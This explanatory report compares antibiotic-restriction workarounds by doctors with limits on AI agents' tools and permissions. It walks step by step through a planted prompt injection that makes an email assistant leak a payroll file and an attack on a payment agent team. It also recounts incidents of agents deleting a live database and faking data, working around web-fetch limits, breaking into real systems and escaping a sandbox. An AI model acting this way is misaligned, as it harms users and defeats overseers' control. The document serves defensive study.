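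If failing to cover a resistant infection is nine times as harmful as giving an unnecessarily broad antibiotic, doctors should start with a broad one when the chance of a resistant infection exceeds 10%. The INSPIRE prompts used the same threshold, although the experts who chose it may have reasoned differently. If failing to cover a resistant infection in septic shock were 49 times as harmful, the threshold would fall to 2%.

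Taken at face value, Rhee and colleagues' results would put the threshold for sepsis near 50%, because inadequate treatment and needlessly broad treatment were associated with similar increases in deaths. That is almost certainly too high. Some of the deaths associated with needlessly broad treatment were probably due to the illness itself, and a meta-analysis they cite found a much larger effect of inadequate treatment, with odds of death 60% higher. However, *Mortality After Delay of Adequate Empiric Antimicrobial Treatment of Bloodstream Infection*, a study in which few patients had sepsis, concludes that doctors may overestimate the danger of an inadequate first antibiotic for patients at low risk.

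Better information helps more than any fixed rule, because it moves *p* towards zero or one. Rhee and colleagues and ContagionLive's *Lessons from the MERINO Trial* recommend faster tests for resistance, which would let doctors give broader treatment early to the patients who need it and spare the others. But the tests have to be reliable. ContagionLive estimates that one genetic test would detect about 74% of the ceftriaxone-resistant infections in MERINO, so a doctor who relied on a negative result would miss the other quarter.

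For a deployer, *p* is the chance that a task will need something the narrow configuration lacks. The retailer can estimate this from its logs, but a company setting up an agent for open-ended research has much less evidence and may have to allow the agent more from the start. MERINO is also a reason to check the estimate after deployment. A trial run may suggest that an agent can manage without a permission but, like the test strips, be wrong about the cases that matter most.

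## How clinicians get round antibiotic restrictions

Some doctors who think a restriction is wrong for a patient use a workaround instead of arguing with the specialist. This gets them the restricted drug without meeting the purpose of the rule. The workarounds that researchers have documented mostly rely on a gap in time, category or information. Nobody may be checking when the doctor places the order, the rule may depend on which diagnosis the doctor chooses to record, or the specialist may have to rely on what the doctor says about the patient.

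Many doctors use workarounds even when they approve of the programme. Szymczak, Kitt and colleagues (2019), in *Threatened efficiency not autonomy*, surveyed prescribers at a large children's hospital that mainly used prior approval. Among the 160 who replied, 92.4% agreed that the programme improved care, but 68.7% reported occasional workarounds. Some did this because they didn't want to change a treatment that seemed to be working, and others because they wanted to do everything possible for the patient. The 68.7% is a share of prescribers, not prescriptions, so we can't use it to work out how many patients received a restricted drug this way.

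### Waiting until nobody has to approve the order

A US government summary of the research, *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials*, describes an academic hospital in Pennsylvania where doctors had to page an infection specialist for approval to use restricted antibiotics between 8 am and 10 pm. Overnight they could start a restricted drug without asking, but they needed approval the next day to continue it.

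*Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues, 2015) looked for signs that doctors were waiting until 10 pm, when approval ended, to order restricted drugs. Restricted drugs made up 57.0% of antibiotic orders in the hour after 10 pm and 49.9% at other times. This seven-point gap implies a larger proportional rise in restricted orders. If doctors kept ordering 50 unrestricted drugs, restricted orders would have to rise from about 50 to about 66 to reach 57% of the total, so roughly a quarter of the restricted orders in that hour would be extra.

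LaRosa and colleagues also compared restricted drugs ordered in the hour after 10 pm with those ordered in the hour before. For surgical patients, 60.0% of the later orders continued once the programme reopened, compared with 98.1% of the earlier ones; for other patients, the figures were 70.8% and 84.2%. They called waiting until after 10 pm to order these drugs "stealth dosing" and concluded that the late orders were more likely to be unnecessary or to conflict with guidelines.

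The difference in continuation is weaker evidence than it seems that doctors waited until 10 pm to avoid needing approval. Orders placed before then had already needed a specialist's approval, while later orders were first checked the next morning, so more of the later orders would have ended early even if no doctor had waited. The rise at 10 pm is better evidence, but comparing it with all other hours combined can't distinguish a rush at 10 pm from heavier use of restricted drugs throughout the night.

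The Pennsylvania results may instead reflect worse prescribing at night. *The relationship of prescriber training level to restricted antibiotic prescribing appropriateness* (Greidanus, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2025) tests this indirectly at a hospital in Edmonton, Canada. Specialists there reviewed restricted antibiotics after doctors had prescribed them, so doctors had no reason to wait until approval hours ended. The reviewers judged 31.5% of 3,687 prescriptions inappropriate. Orders placed between 6 pm and 8 am were about as likely to be appropriate as daytime ones (odds ratio 0.93, 95% interval 0.79 to 1.10), although weekend orders were less likely to be (0.71, 0.60 to 0.84). This makes tiredness or thin staffing at night a less likely explanation for the Pennsylvania results. But the Canadian study left out drugs that doctors stopped before the review, so it would have missed many needless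 overnight doses.

The Pennsylvania study appeared in print in 2007, but many hospitals still relax their rules at night. Among 49 US children's hospital programmes that required approval, 30 let doctors start restricted drugs overnight, according to *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*. One practical reason is that somebody has to answer the calls. Texas Children's Hospital introduced a night exemption for meropenem in November 2023, after an increase in overnight requests led to concerns about the workload of the doctors who approved them. Doctors could order one dose between 10 pm and 6 am but had to consult a specialist to continue.

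Hellner, Stimes and Palazzi (2026), in *Overnight Meropenem Approval at Stand-Alone Children's Hospital*, found 56 overnight courses in the next ten and a half months. Only six broke the rule by including more than one dose during the night, and 26 were for patients with a history of resistant bacteria that required meropenem. The exemption doesn't seem to have led to a large number of orders. However, the study mainly measured whether doctors kept to the one-dose limit, so a doctor who waited until 10 pm to order a single dose would have counted as compliant.

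### Changing the recorded diagnosis

In May 1998, the University of Virginia Hospital's recorded rate of hospital-acquired infections suddenly rose 30%, from 11 to 14.3 per 1,000 patient-days, after a long stable period. An extensive investigation found no real outbreak (Calfee, Brooks and colleagues, 2003, *A pseudo-outbreak of nosocomial infections*).

The rise in reported infections began in the same month as a new antibiotic management programme, and on the same adult wards. It affected all four major body sites, whereas a contaminated device or a single spreading bacterium would usually cause a more specific pattern. It also began months before antibiotic use changed significantly, so the programme could hardly have caused infections by leaving patients untreated. A greater share of the infections that surveillance nurses reported was now based on a doctor's diagnosis rather than on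 specific clinical criteria.

After doctors were required to document an infection to justify an antibiotic, reported infections in which the laboratory had found no bacterium roughly doubled. David Calfee told Hospital Infection Control (*Antibiotic controls set loose a pseudo-outbreak*, 2000) that doctors had probably been treating the same doubtful cases all along, such as a patient with a fever who might have pneumonia, without writing down a diagnosis. Some of the added diagnoses may have been honest, since a doctor who suspects pneumonia and treats it has reason to write "pneumonia" in the notes.

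Relabelling also doesn't explain the whole 30% increase in the rate. The number of infections rose by only 17%, from 146 to 171 a month, while the hospital was admitting fewer patients and sending them home sooner. Calfee attributed about half of the increase in the rate to the resulting fall in patient-days. The monthly figures are consistent with that, because they imply that patient-days fell by about 10%.

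Relabelling is particularly troublesome because it corrupts the data hospitals use to judge a programme. If the Virginia hospital had measured antibiotic use per recorded infection, the 17% rise in recorded infections would have made use appear to fall by about 15% (1 − 1/1.17) with no change in prescribing. If it had judged the programme by its infection rate, the programme would have appeared to harm patients. A company that judges an AI restriction by the reasons employees type into a request form could be misled in the same way.

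Prescribing software can make it easier to get round antibiotic restrictions. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a systematic review, describes a system in which some prescribers typed nonsense into the reason box and said they did it to get through antibiotic approval. Their entries also became less accurate with each extra reason the software offered. In another study, picking a reason from a list led to more appropriate choices of drug, but the odds that the reason was accurate were a quarter of those with free text.

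The review also covers two interrupted time series studies of attempts to reduce inappropriate use of antibiotics or acid-suppressing drugs. Orders with an inappropriate reason fell, but total use stayed the same. Relabelling would produce this pattern, but so could a coincidental rise in justified prescribing.

Doctors may change the diagnosis they record even when nobody can refuse them the drug. Outpatient clinics often judge doctors by how often they prescribe antibiotics for illnesses that never need them, such as bronchitis. According to *Implementing with intention*, doctors who prescribe heavily are more likely to record these illnesses as something that may justify an antibiotic, such as sinusitis. Part of this difference may reflect real disagreement about the diagnosis. *Mixed-method evaluation of interactive provider dashboards for comparison of outpatient antibiotic prescribing*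 notes that only a few earlier studies of feedback in walk-in clinics and emergency departments checked whether doctors had changed the diagnoses they recorded. Some of the improvement in the other studies could therefore come from changes in recorded diagnoses rather than in prescribing.

### Inaccurate information in approval calls

A specialist who approves drugs by telephone often depends on the caller's description of the patient. *Inaccurate Communications in Telephone Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Paris and colleagues, 2017) compared what doctors said in such calls with the patients' medical records. In 39% of calls (95% interval 31% to 48%), the caller got at least one clinically important type of information wrong, such as which antibiotics the patient was already taking.

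The odds of an inaccuracy were about twice as high in calls from surgical teams as in other calls. They were also about twice as high when a doctor training in infectious diseases took the call as when a pharmacist did. Pharmacists may have asked more precise questions or checked the record more often, but the association alone can't show why their calls were more accurate.

These errors seem to have affected the advice. In *Effect of Communication Errors During Calls to an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Linkin, Fishman and colleagues, 2015), a panel of experts read case summaries drawn from the medical records and judged the specialists' recommendations in 200 calls. The panel agreed on 163 of them. Inaccurate information was associated with 2.2 times the odds of an inappropriate recommendation, after adjustment for other differences between the calls. For errors about laboratory findings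 on the patient's bacteria, the odds were 7.5 times as high. When the panel judged a recommendation inappropriate, the most common reason was that the patient hadn't needed an antibiotic.

Most of the errors may have been innocent. A tired junior doctor can easily misremember a result, and comparing a call with a record doesn't reveal the caller's motive. The record can also be wrong. The two studies appeared in print in 2006 and 2007, and approvers who can now see the full electronic record may catch more mistakes.

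Some doctors admit they would lie to get an antibiotic approved. Seemungal and Bruno (2011), in *Attitudes of Housestaff towards a Prior Authorization Based Antimicrobial Stewardship Program*, surveyed the junior doctors at a 496-bed teaching hospital, and 116 of 285 replied. One in ten said they would make up clinical information to get the antibiotic they wanted if they thought approval was unlikely. The share was 29% among those who thought the programme was a bad idea and 6% among the rest. Seemungal and Bruno conclude that these doctors admitted to attempting to bypass the programme, but the doctors had only said what they would do. On the other hand, some doctors who had lied may not have wanted to say so, or may not have returned the survey.

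### Missing approvals and borrowed drugs

An order for a restricted drug can lack a recorded approval for reasons other than evasion. In *Stealth Stewardship*, Kim, Greenfield and colleagues (2023) reviewed 179 restricted orders at Virginia Commonwealth University's hospital, excluding those from hours when no approval was needed. They found no documented approval for 43 (24%). But in 20 of those cases infection specialists were already seeing the patient, and in another 16 the treatment had been approved but continued past the agreed date. Kim and colleagues mainly blame staff turnover, frequent handovers and a lack of continuing education. Counting all 43 as evasion would greatly overstate the problem, although the 16 overlong courses could still have harmed patients.

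Doctors and nurses can also get restricted drugs without going through a pharmacist. Burton, O'Driscoll and Fleming (2022), in *The protected antimicrobial process in a University Teaching Hospital*, interviewed 15 staff at an Irish hospital where the pharmacy normally released restricted drugs only after a doctor had completed a form. One pharmacist said that when a ward had meropenem left over from a patient with approval, another patient could receive it for a day or more before the pharmacy knew, even though it "could be totally inappropriate" for them. At night, nurses borrowed drugs from other wards or had a senior nurse open the pharmacy, whether or not anyone had filled in the form.

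The nurses felt obliged to obtain the drug because a doctor had prescribed it. The pharmacists also made exceptions, sometimes releasing one vial straight away and asking for the form before supplying more. This evidence comes from fifteen short interviews, so we can't tell from it how often any of this happened.

### Delayed doses and loss of trust

Restrictions also affect doctors who follow them. *Impact of a restrictive antimicrobial policy* (2010) measured how long patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital waited for the first dose of an antibiotic ordered "stat" (urgently). As in Pennsylvania, doctors needed approval for restricted drugs from 8 am to 10 pm, so the study could compare restricted drugs with unrestricted ones both when the rule applied and when it didn't. It covers 3,251 orders over a year.

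| Urgent orders that arrived late | 8 am to 10 pm | 10 pm to 8 am |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted, more than 1 hour | 46.1% | 38.8% |
| Unrestricted, more than 1 hour | 36.4% | 36.6% |
| Restricted, more than 2 hours | 24.0% | 16.4% |
| Unrestricted, more than 2 hours | 15.1% | 14.3% |

During the hours when the rule applied, delays of more than an hour were 7.3 percentage points more common for restricted drugs and 0.2 points less common for unrestricted drugs. The 7.5-point difference suggests that the need for approval pushed the delay past an hour for about one in 13 urgent daytime orders for restricted drugs. A busier daytime pharmacy doesn't explain the gap well, because it should have slowed both kinds of drug. Doctors may have been slow to ask for approval after entering the order, but the rule would still have caused that delay.

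The study didn't record whether patients came to harm, and some of the "stat" orders probably weren't urgent. It also left out most intensive care patients, for whom delay matters most, because their units didn't yet use the hospital's ordering software. It measured delay from when the doctor placed the order, so it would have missed any delay caused by a doctor who waited until 10 pm to place it.

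The evidence on trust is weaker. The Cochrane reviewers warned that restriction could damage communication and trust between infection specialists and ward teams, but they had only low-certainty evidence for this. *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients*, a later review, repeats the warning in arguing for enablement. In Seemungal and Bruno's survey, half of the junior doctors found calling for approval frustrating and 56% thought it significantly delayed treatment, even though 76% said specialists answered promptly.

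Clinicians don't always mistrust these programmes. At the children's hospital, 73.8% of prescribers told Szymczak and colleagues that the programme took their judgement seriously. Their most common complaint was inefficiency, including too many phone calls and delays between the approval of a drug and its release from the pharmacy. The Irish staff also spoke well of their specialists, who were often on the wards and easy to approach.

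### What reduces workarounds

None of these studies randomly assigned doctors or wards to a remedy for workarounds, so hospitals have to choose one using weaker evidence.

| Gap | Possible remedy | Evidence for it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Let doctors give the first urgent dose at any hour, then require approval | At Johns Hopkins, the extra delay largely disappeared during exempt hours | Some patients get a dose they didn't need, and doctors can call any order urgent |
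| Category | Count antibiotics across all related diagnoses | Changing the label within the group no longer changes the count | The count can't show which prescriptions were justified |
| Information | Check key facts in the record before approving | Wrong laboratory findings had the strongest link with poor advice | Checking takes time, and the record may be wrong |

Exempting the first urgent dose, as the Johns Hopkins study suggested, would remove the reason to wait until 10 pm and much of the delay. The specialist would then review the order before the second dose, when more may be known about the patient. But the hospital could no longer prevent needless first doses in urgent orders, and some doctors would probably start marking routine orders as urgent.

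As a compromise, Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis let doctors place provisional orders for restricted drugs. *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* (Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) found that 72% of the orders that stayed provisional met the hospital's criteria, compared with 97% of those that infection specialists started. When a specialist's order followed a provisional one, all the orders met the criteria, but 24% of these patients had their treatment interrupted. A hospital that lets doctors start treatment provisionally therefore has to make sure that patients don't miss the next dose while the specialist takes over.

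To counter relabelling, *Implementing with intention* recommends a measure that combines respiratory diagnoses, whether or not they justify an antibiotic. A doctor can't improve their score by recording bronchitis as sinusitis, because the measure includes both. The INSPIRE trials guarded against a similar risk by using discharge diagnoses.

Better forms would prevent some of the accidental failures. Staff at the Irish hospital couldn't always find the paper form, and some wards had two versions of it. Burton and colleagues cite a study in which a computerised form increased both compliance with the approval process and the number of approvals that doctors obtained within 24 hours. But an electronic form wouldn't stop a ward from using another patient's meropenem unless the hospital also tracked the leftover stock.

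Persuading doctors that the restriction is worthwhile may reduce lying, since the junior doctors who opposed the programme were much more willing to invent information. But causation could run the other way, if doctors came to oppose the programme after specialists refused their requests. Persuasion also has limits, since most prescribers at the children's hospital valued the programme but still occasionally worked around it. Szymczak and colleagues recommend regularly asking prescribers what gets in their way, which would at least help a hospital find delays and needless calls it can cut without loosening the restriction.

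## Limiting an AI agent's tools and permissions

Doctors who got around antibiotic rules mostly did so when nobody was checking, or by giving a specialist information that the specialist didn't verify. Software that checks every action an AI agent requests makes both harder. In benchmark tests, removing the tools a task doesn't need has cut successful prompt injections from about half of attempts to less than a tenth. Removing tools has also stopped agents from finishing some harmless tasks, and it can't prevent an agent from doing harm with the tools it still has.

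### How agents get tools they don't need

To connect a tool, the deployer's software gives the model a written description of what the tool does and what details it needs, such as a recipient and a message. The software also holds a credential, such as a password or access token, and uses it to act on an account when the model requests the tool. The credential often allows much more than the job requires. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. While reading public comments on a project, the agent came across an instruction to publish data from the owner's private projects. It published the data, which it could access because its token covered all of those projects.

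Deployers often grant broad access because they can't predict what users will ask for. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends withdrawing or reducing an agent's permissions as soon as each task ends.

An agent that has both a weak tool and a powerful one may use the powerful one even when the weak one would be enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries two remedies, both of which depend on the model choosing well. One is an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level of privilege before moving up. The other is further training to use a more powerful tool only as a last resort, even after a temporary failure.

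### An email assistant with and without the right to send

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to summarise the morning's email and answer anything urgent. The assistant can search the mailbox, open messages and send replies. One message looks like a stranger's enquiry about a conference, but it contains a line telling AI assistants to forward the latest payroll file to an outside address. The harm would happen like this:

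1. The software sends the model the worker's request and the list of tools.
2. The model requests the unread messages, and the software adds their text to the model's input, including the planted line.
3. The model follows the planted line and requests a search for the payroll file.
4. The software runs the search, because the worker's account can open the file.
5. The model requests a message to the outside address with the file attached, and the software sends it.

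If the assistant cannot send messages, the attack fails at the last step, even if the planted line has completely misled the model. The assistant could still attach the file to a draft, and a worker who approves everything might send it. It could also mislead the worker, for example by putting a false phone number in the summary.

Removing the send tool altogether is only one of the options:

| What the assistant can do | What a planted instruction could still cause | What the worker loses |
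|---|---|---|
| Read all mail and send to anyone | Any message to anyone, with any file in the mailbox | Nothing |
| Read all mail and reply only to the sender | A leak to the attacker, if the attacker is the sender | Forwarding to colleagues |
| Read all mail and send only to colleagues | A misleading message, or a file the colleague shouldn't see | Automatic replies to outsiders |
| Read all mail and write drafts | A harmful draft or a misleading summary | Time spent checking and sending replies |
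| Read one conversation and reply within it | A misleading reply, or a leak of that conversation | Replies that need information from elsewhere |

Allowing the assistant to reply only to the sender gives little protection here because the sender is the attacker. This restriction becomes much more useful if the assistant is also limited to reading the conversation it is answering, because it then can't open the payroll file.

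This agrees with Meta's "Rule of Two", a rule of thumb that Alhindi uses to check agents. An agent should have no more than two of three properties: it reads text from untrusted sources, it can reach private data, and it can change things or send things out. The assistant that reads all mail and sends to anyone has all three. Taking away its permission to send removes the third, and confining it to one conversation removes most of the second. Deployers can rarely remove the first, since an email assistant usually has to read strangers' messages.

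### Ways to enforce a limit

A deployer can give the agent a separate list of tools for each task. The software should fix the list before the agent reads any outside text, because an instruction planted in that text might otherwise influence the list. The retailer's delivery desk does roughly the same job every day, so it can use one list. A general office assistant needs a new list for each request, and a language model usually has to write it based on the user's words.

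Read-only access works well for an agent that has to look things up but not change them. The database rejects any request to alter or delete a record, whatever the agent intends. The agent can still disclose what it reads, however. Read-only access to the web is riskier than read-only access to a file, because every page request sends information to someone else's server.

Coding agents usually need more than read-only access, so a deployer can run them in a sealed environment (a sandbox). If the sandbox contains a test copy of a database, the agent can try out its code without touching real records.

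Permission rules can also limit how an agent uses a tool it needs, as the retailer's £50 ceiling does. *Progent* (2025) checks the details of every tool call against a set of rules. Some rules apply to all tasks, and a language model can write others to suit the user's request.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that Progent doesn't cover the text an agent gives the user. Progent has an option to let a model update the rules during a task, but the paper also finds that hostile text returned by a tool might lead that model to loosen them.

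CaMeL, a 2025 design that Alhindi describes, separates untrusted text from the power to act. A trusted model writes a plan from the user's request alone, before any outside text arrives. Another program carries out the plan and tracks where each piece of information came from. A rule can then block a payment if the recipient's details came from an email. In the office example, the assistant could still send messages, but not to an address found in the stranger's message. But a plan written in advance works badly when something unexpected comes up, such as an email that needs a different kind of answer.

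Developers also train models to distinguish instructions from data. This makes prompt injection less likely to work, but attackers who adapt their text still succeed, and the training doesn't limit what a misled model can do.

### How well tool limits work in tests

Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark. It gives an agent a task in a simulated workplace, such as paying a bill or summarising a chat channel, and plants an attacker's instruction in the data that the agent's tools return. It scores both whether the agent finished the task and whether the attack succeeded, because an agent could avoid every attack by doing nothing.

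Alhindi ran AgentDojo's banking and workplace chat tasks with GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. The agent attempted 249 cases with an attack and 37 tasks without one, three times each. It could use every tool in one condition, while in the other the operating system blocked any tool the task didn't need. The model saw the same list of tools in both conditions, so the only difference was which tools the operating system allowed.

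| Outcome | Every tool allowed | Only the task's tools allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 48% | 7% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |

The fall in successful attacks is far too large to be due to chance. Alhindi describes the drop in completed tasks as not significant, but with only 37 attack-free tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop. If the ten-point drop is real, the limits prevented the agent from finishing about one in seven tasks it would otherwise have completed. Some tasks failed because the model requested a tool it could see but wasn't allowed to use, so hiding those tools might recover some of the lost completions.

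With every tool allowed, 358 attacks succeeded over the three runs. With limited tools, the system stopped 233 of these by blocking a tool that the attack needed, and 35 still succeeded using only permitted tools. The other 90 failed for other reasons, such as the model not following the planted instruction that time.

The 7% figure depends partly on how easily GPT-4o mini is misled, so Alhindi also tested a worst case in which a script replaced the model and made every request the attacker's goal required. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with every tool allowed and in 67 with the limits on. The limits therefore stopped 73% of these attacks without any help from the model, and this figure is a better guide to the protection they can guarantee.

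Even that figure depends on very good tool lists. Alhindi took them from the benchmark's own solutions, whereas a deployer must set permissions without knowing exactly how the agent will do the job. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) tested a more realistic method, which derives a plan from the user's request and flags any tool call that doesn't fit. This cut the attack success rate, initially 45.7%, by about 93%. However, at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out.

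The study applied its checks to recordings of an agent's earlier runs. A recorded agent can't look for a way round a blocked request, so the method may look safer than it is. It also can't finish the job by another permitted route, which makes the loss of work look worse. A simpler filter included with AgentDojo, which uses a language model to choose the tools, let 6.5% of attacks succeed with no loss of completed tasks. The study's strictest version cut this to 2.0%, but each added check flagged more harmless work.

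A failure rate of around 15% would annoy users, but it is not far from what hospitals accept. In the INSPIRE pneumonia trial, 10.8% of patients in the hospitals with prompts later needed a broader drug, which their doctors could prescribe. An agent that lacks a tool needs a similarly quick way to get it, preferably one that planted text can't trigger.

### Whether newer models still need the limits

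The same study included a small pilot with an agent that was much harder to mislead. With no defence in place, the agent encountered the planted text in all 20 runs and never followed it. The study concludes that its main results describe protection for older, more susceptible agents. But 20 runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. An agent that followed planted instructions 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 20 independent runs without a failure.

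*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) found the opposite with carefully crafted attacks. It tested four models, running 500 attacks on each in each of two set-ups. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agent chose each step as it went along, and 79.05% when it made a plan first. More capable models tended to be more vulnerable, apparently because they were better at following complicated instructions.

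The two results are compatible because the models, tasks and attack texts were different. The second is probably closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, and the first to how a good current model handles a crude attack. A deployer usually can't know which kind of attack to expect. Neither kind can make an agent use a send tool it doesn't have, so the limit is worth having even if a newer model rarely needs it.

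### When several agents share the work

When a job is divided between agents, the group can have broad access even if each agent's access is narrow. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One read the suppliers' emails, another compared invoices with orders, a third approved payments, and a fourth made them. The fifth assigned the work and kept the bank's list of payees. No single agent broke the Rule of Two. But the agents passed text to one another, so an instruction hidden in an email could reach an agent that could read private records and change the list of payees.

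To test this, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a planted request to change the supplier's bank account. The request reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven the agent changed the account. In one of those it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. The attacker received no money during the test, but the next payments would have gone to the wrong accounts.

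Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a small program that copied only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each message. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. This worked because the team needed only a few fixed pieces of information. A team that answers complaints has to read what customers wrote, so the deployer would have to limit the agents' access to private data or their power to act instead.

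### The Replit database deletion

These benchmarks measure attacks, but an agent can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), the agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter the code, deleted a live database and made up data to cover the error.

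Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself after the agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work, although the OECD entry describes the loss as permanent. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company then began automatically separating development databases from those that run live products, improved its system for restoring data, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

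Lemkin's clear instructions didn't protect the database. The mistake did serious damage because the agent had access to live data, which it probably didn't need, since an agent can usually write and test code on a copy. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only the copy. One incident can't show how often coding agents make such mistakes, but it does show why Replit changed the agent's access instead of just telling it more firmly to leave the database alone.

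### Internet access at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies found in 2026 that they had been giving their own models too much access. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious, although many of those transcripts came from work with no internet access.

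Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its rules now require such exercises to run in an environment with no internet access by default, and someone must verify this before each evaluation. Anthropic also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to customer data or model weights.

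Under the new rules, evaluators should also write the boundaries in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access. If such a statement is false, the model may mistake real websites for part of the exercise.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on while testing Claude Mythos 5, whose usual cybersecurity safeguards were again off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

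Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers the company's everyday use of Claude, which makes it a better guide to ordinary deployments, such as handling furniture deliveries, than the behaviour of a model told to break into a system. It describes cases in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got round limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the effects were minimal.

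*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. A web tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented this. Anthropic went further and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

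The web-fetching case fits less well with the argument that deployers should enforce limits outside the model, because Claude got round a limit that was already outside it. OpenAI had a more serious failure in July 2026, when its models escaped a closed test environment through a flaw in the software around it. An agent can't persuade software to lift a limit, but the software can have gaps, and a capable agent trying to finish a task may find them.

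OpenAI responded by adding more barriers. SecurityWeek reports that the company now runs untrusted code in stronger sandboxes and has rearranged its networks so that one compromised job can't open a route to the internet by itself. In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers models from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

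An agent can do a lot of damage in 35 seconds, so the ability to stop it supplements isolation but doesn't replace it. A smaller deployer can follow the same order of priorities. It should first remove access the job doesn't need, through account or network permissions and not just the prompt. It should then have someone try to get past the limit, and set up an alert for when that happens in use.

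### Accidents that fit within the permissions

Least privilege can't prevent an agent from misusing a permission that its job requires. In Alhindi's limited condition, every successful attack used only tools that the task needed. About half used the tool for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill, and the planted instruction named the attacker as the recipient. Even without an attacker, an agent that approves invoices can approve a mistaken one.

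Rules that check the details of a request can prevent some of these accidents. The retailer's software could refuse any refund to a card the customer hadn't used for the order. But a rule can use only the facts the software has, and those may be wrong. In the supplier test, a rule allowing payments only to accounts on file would have failed once the agent changed the file.

Permissions cannot prevent some errors of judgement. If a customer falsely reports that a wardrobe arrived damaged, the refund may still meet every rule the retailer has written. An agent with no tools can still give a customer the wrong delivery date, and the customer may take a day off work for nothing.

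The retailer has to limit the damage from these accidents instead. It could hold refunds for a day so that staff can cancel mistakes, and keep backups of any records the agent can change. It should also limit the daily total, not only each payment. With a £50 ceiling per refund and 1,000 refunds a day, a faulty agent could pay out £50,000 in a day before anyone looked at the accounts. A second ceiling of £2,000 a day would stop it after 40 refunds of £50, although it would also delay valid refunds on busy days.

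## Limiting dangerous subjects by filter, by user and in training

Taking tools away from an agent does little to stop a user who only wants information. Someone planning to break into a hospital's network can carry out the steps by hand if a model explains them well enough. To hinder that person, a developer can filter the subjects the model will discuss, check who is asking, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. AI companies did all three in 2026. The filters have held up well in testing and interrupt harmless work much less than they did at first, but the published figures don't show how much harm they have prevented.

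### One model in two configurations

In spring 2026, Anthropic thought its Mythos model was too disruptive for general release and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later it released a public version, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The new model came out on June 9 in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of organisations that defend networks or run important infrastructure.

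The main difference was a set of classifiers around Fable. They screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic argued that users would find this fallback far better than a refusal, and reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions.

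Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later version, Fable 5.1, describes how the cybersecurity filter works:

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic and picks out anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model reads the conversations that the probe picked out.
3. The system combines the two verdicts and decides whether to block.
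4. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 then answers the blocked request.

Running a second language model on every conversation would be expensive, which is presumably why the probe goes first.

A hospital pharmacy would be doing something similar if it supplied ceftriaxone whenever a doctor ordered meropenem without approval. But while doctors could override the INSPIRE prompt, a Fable user who disagrees with the classifier has to rephrase the request, accept the weaker model's answer, or apply for verified access.

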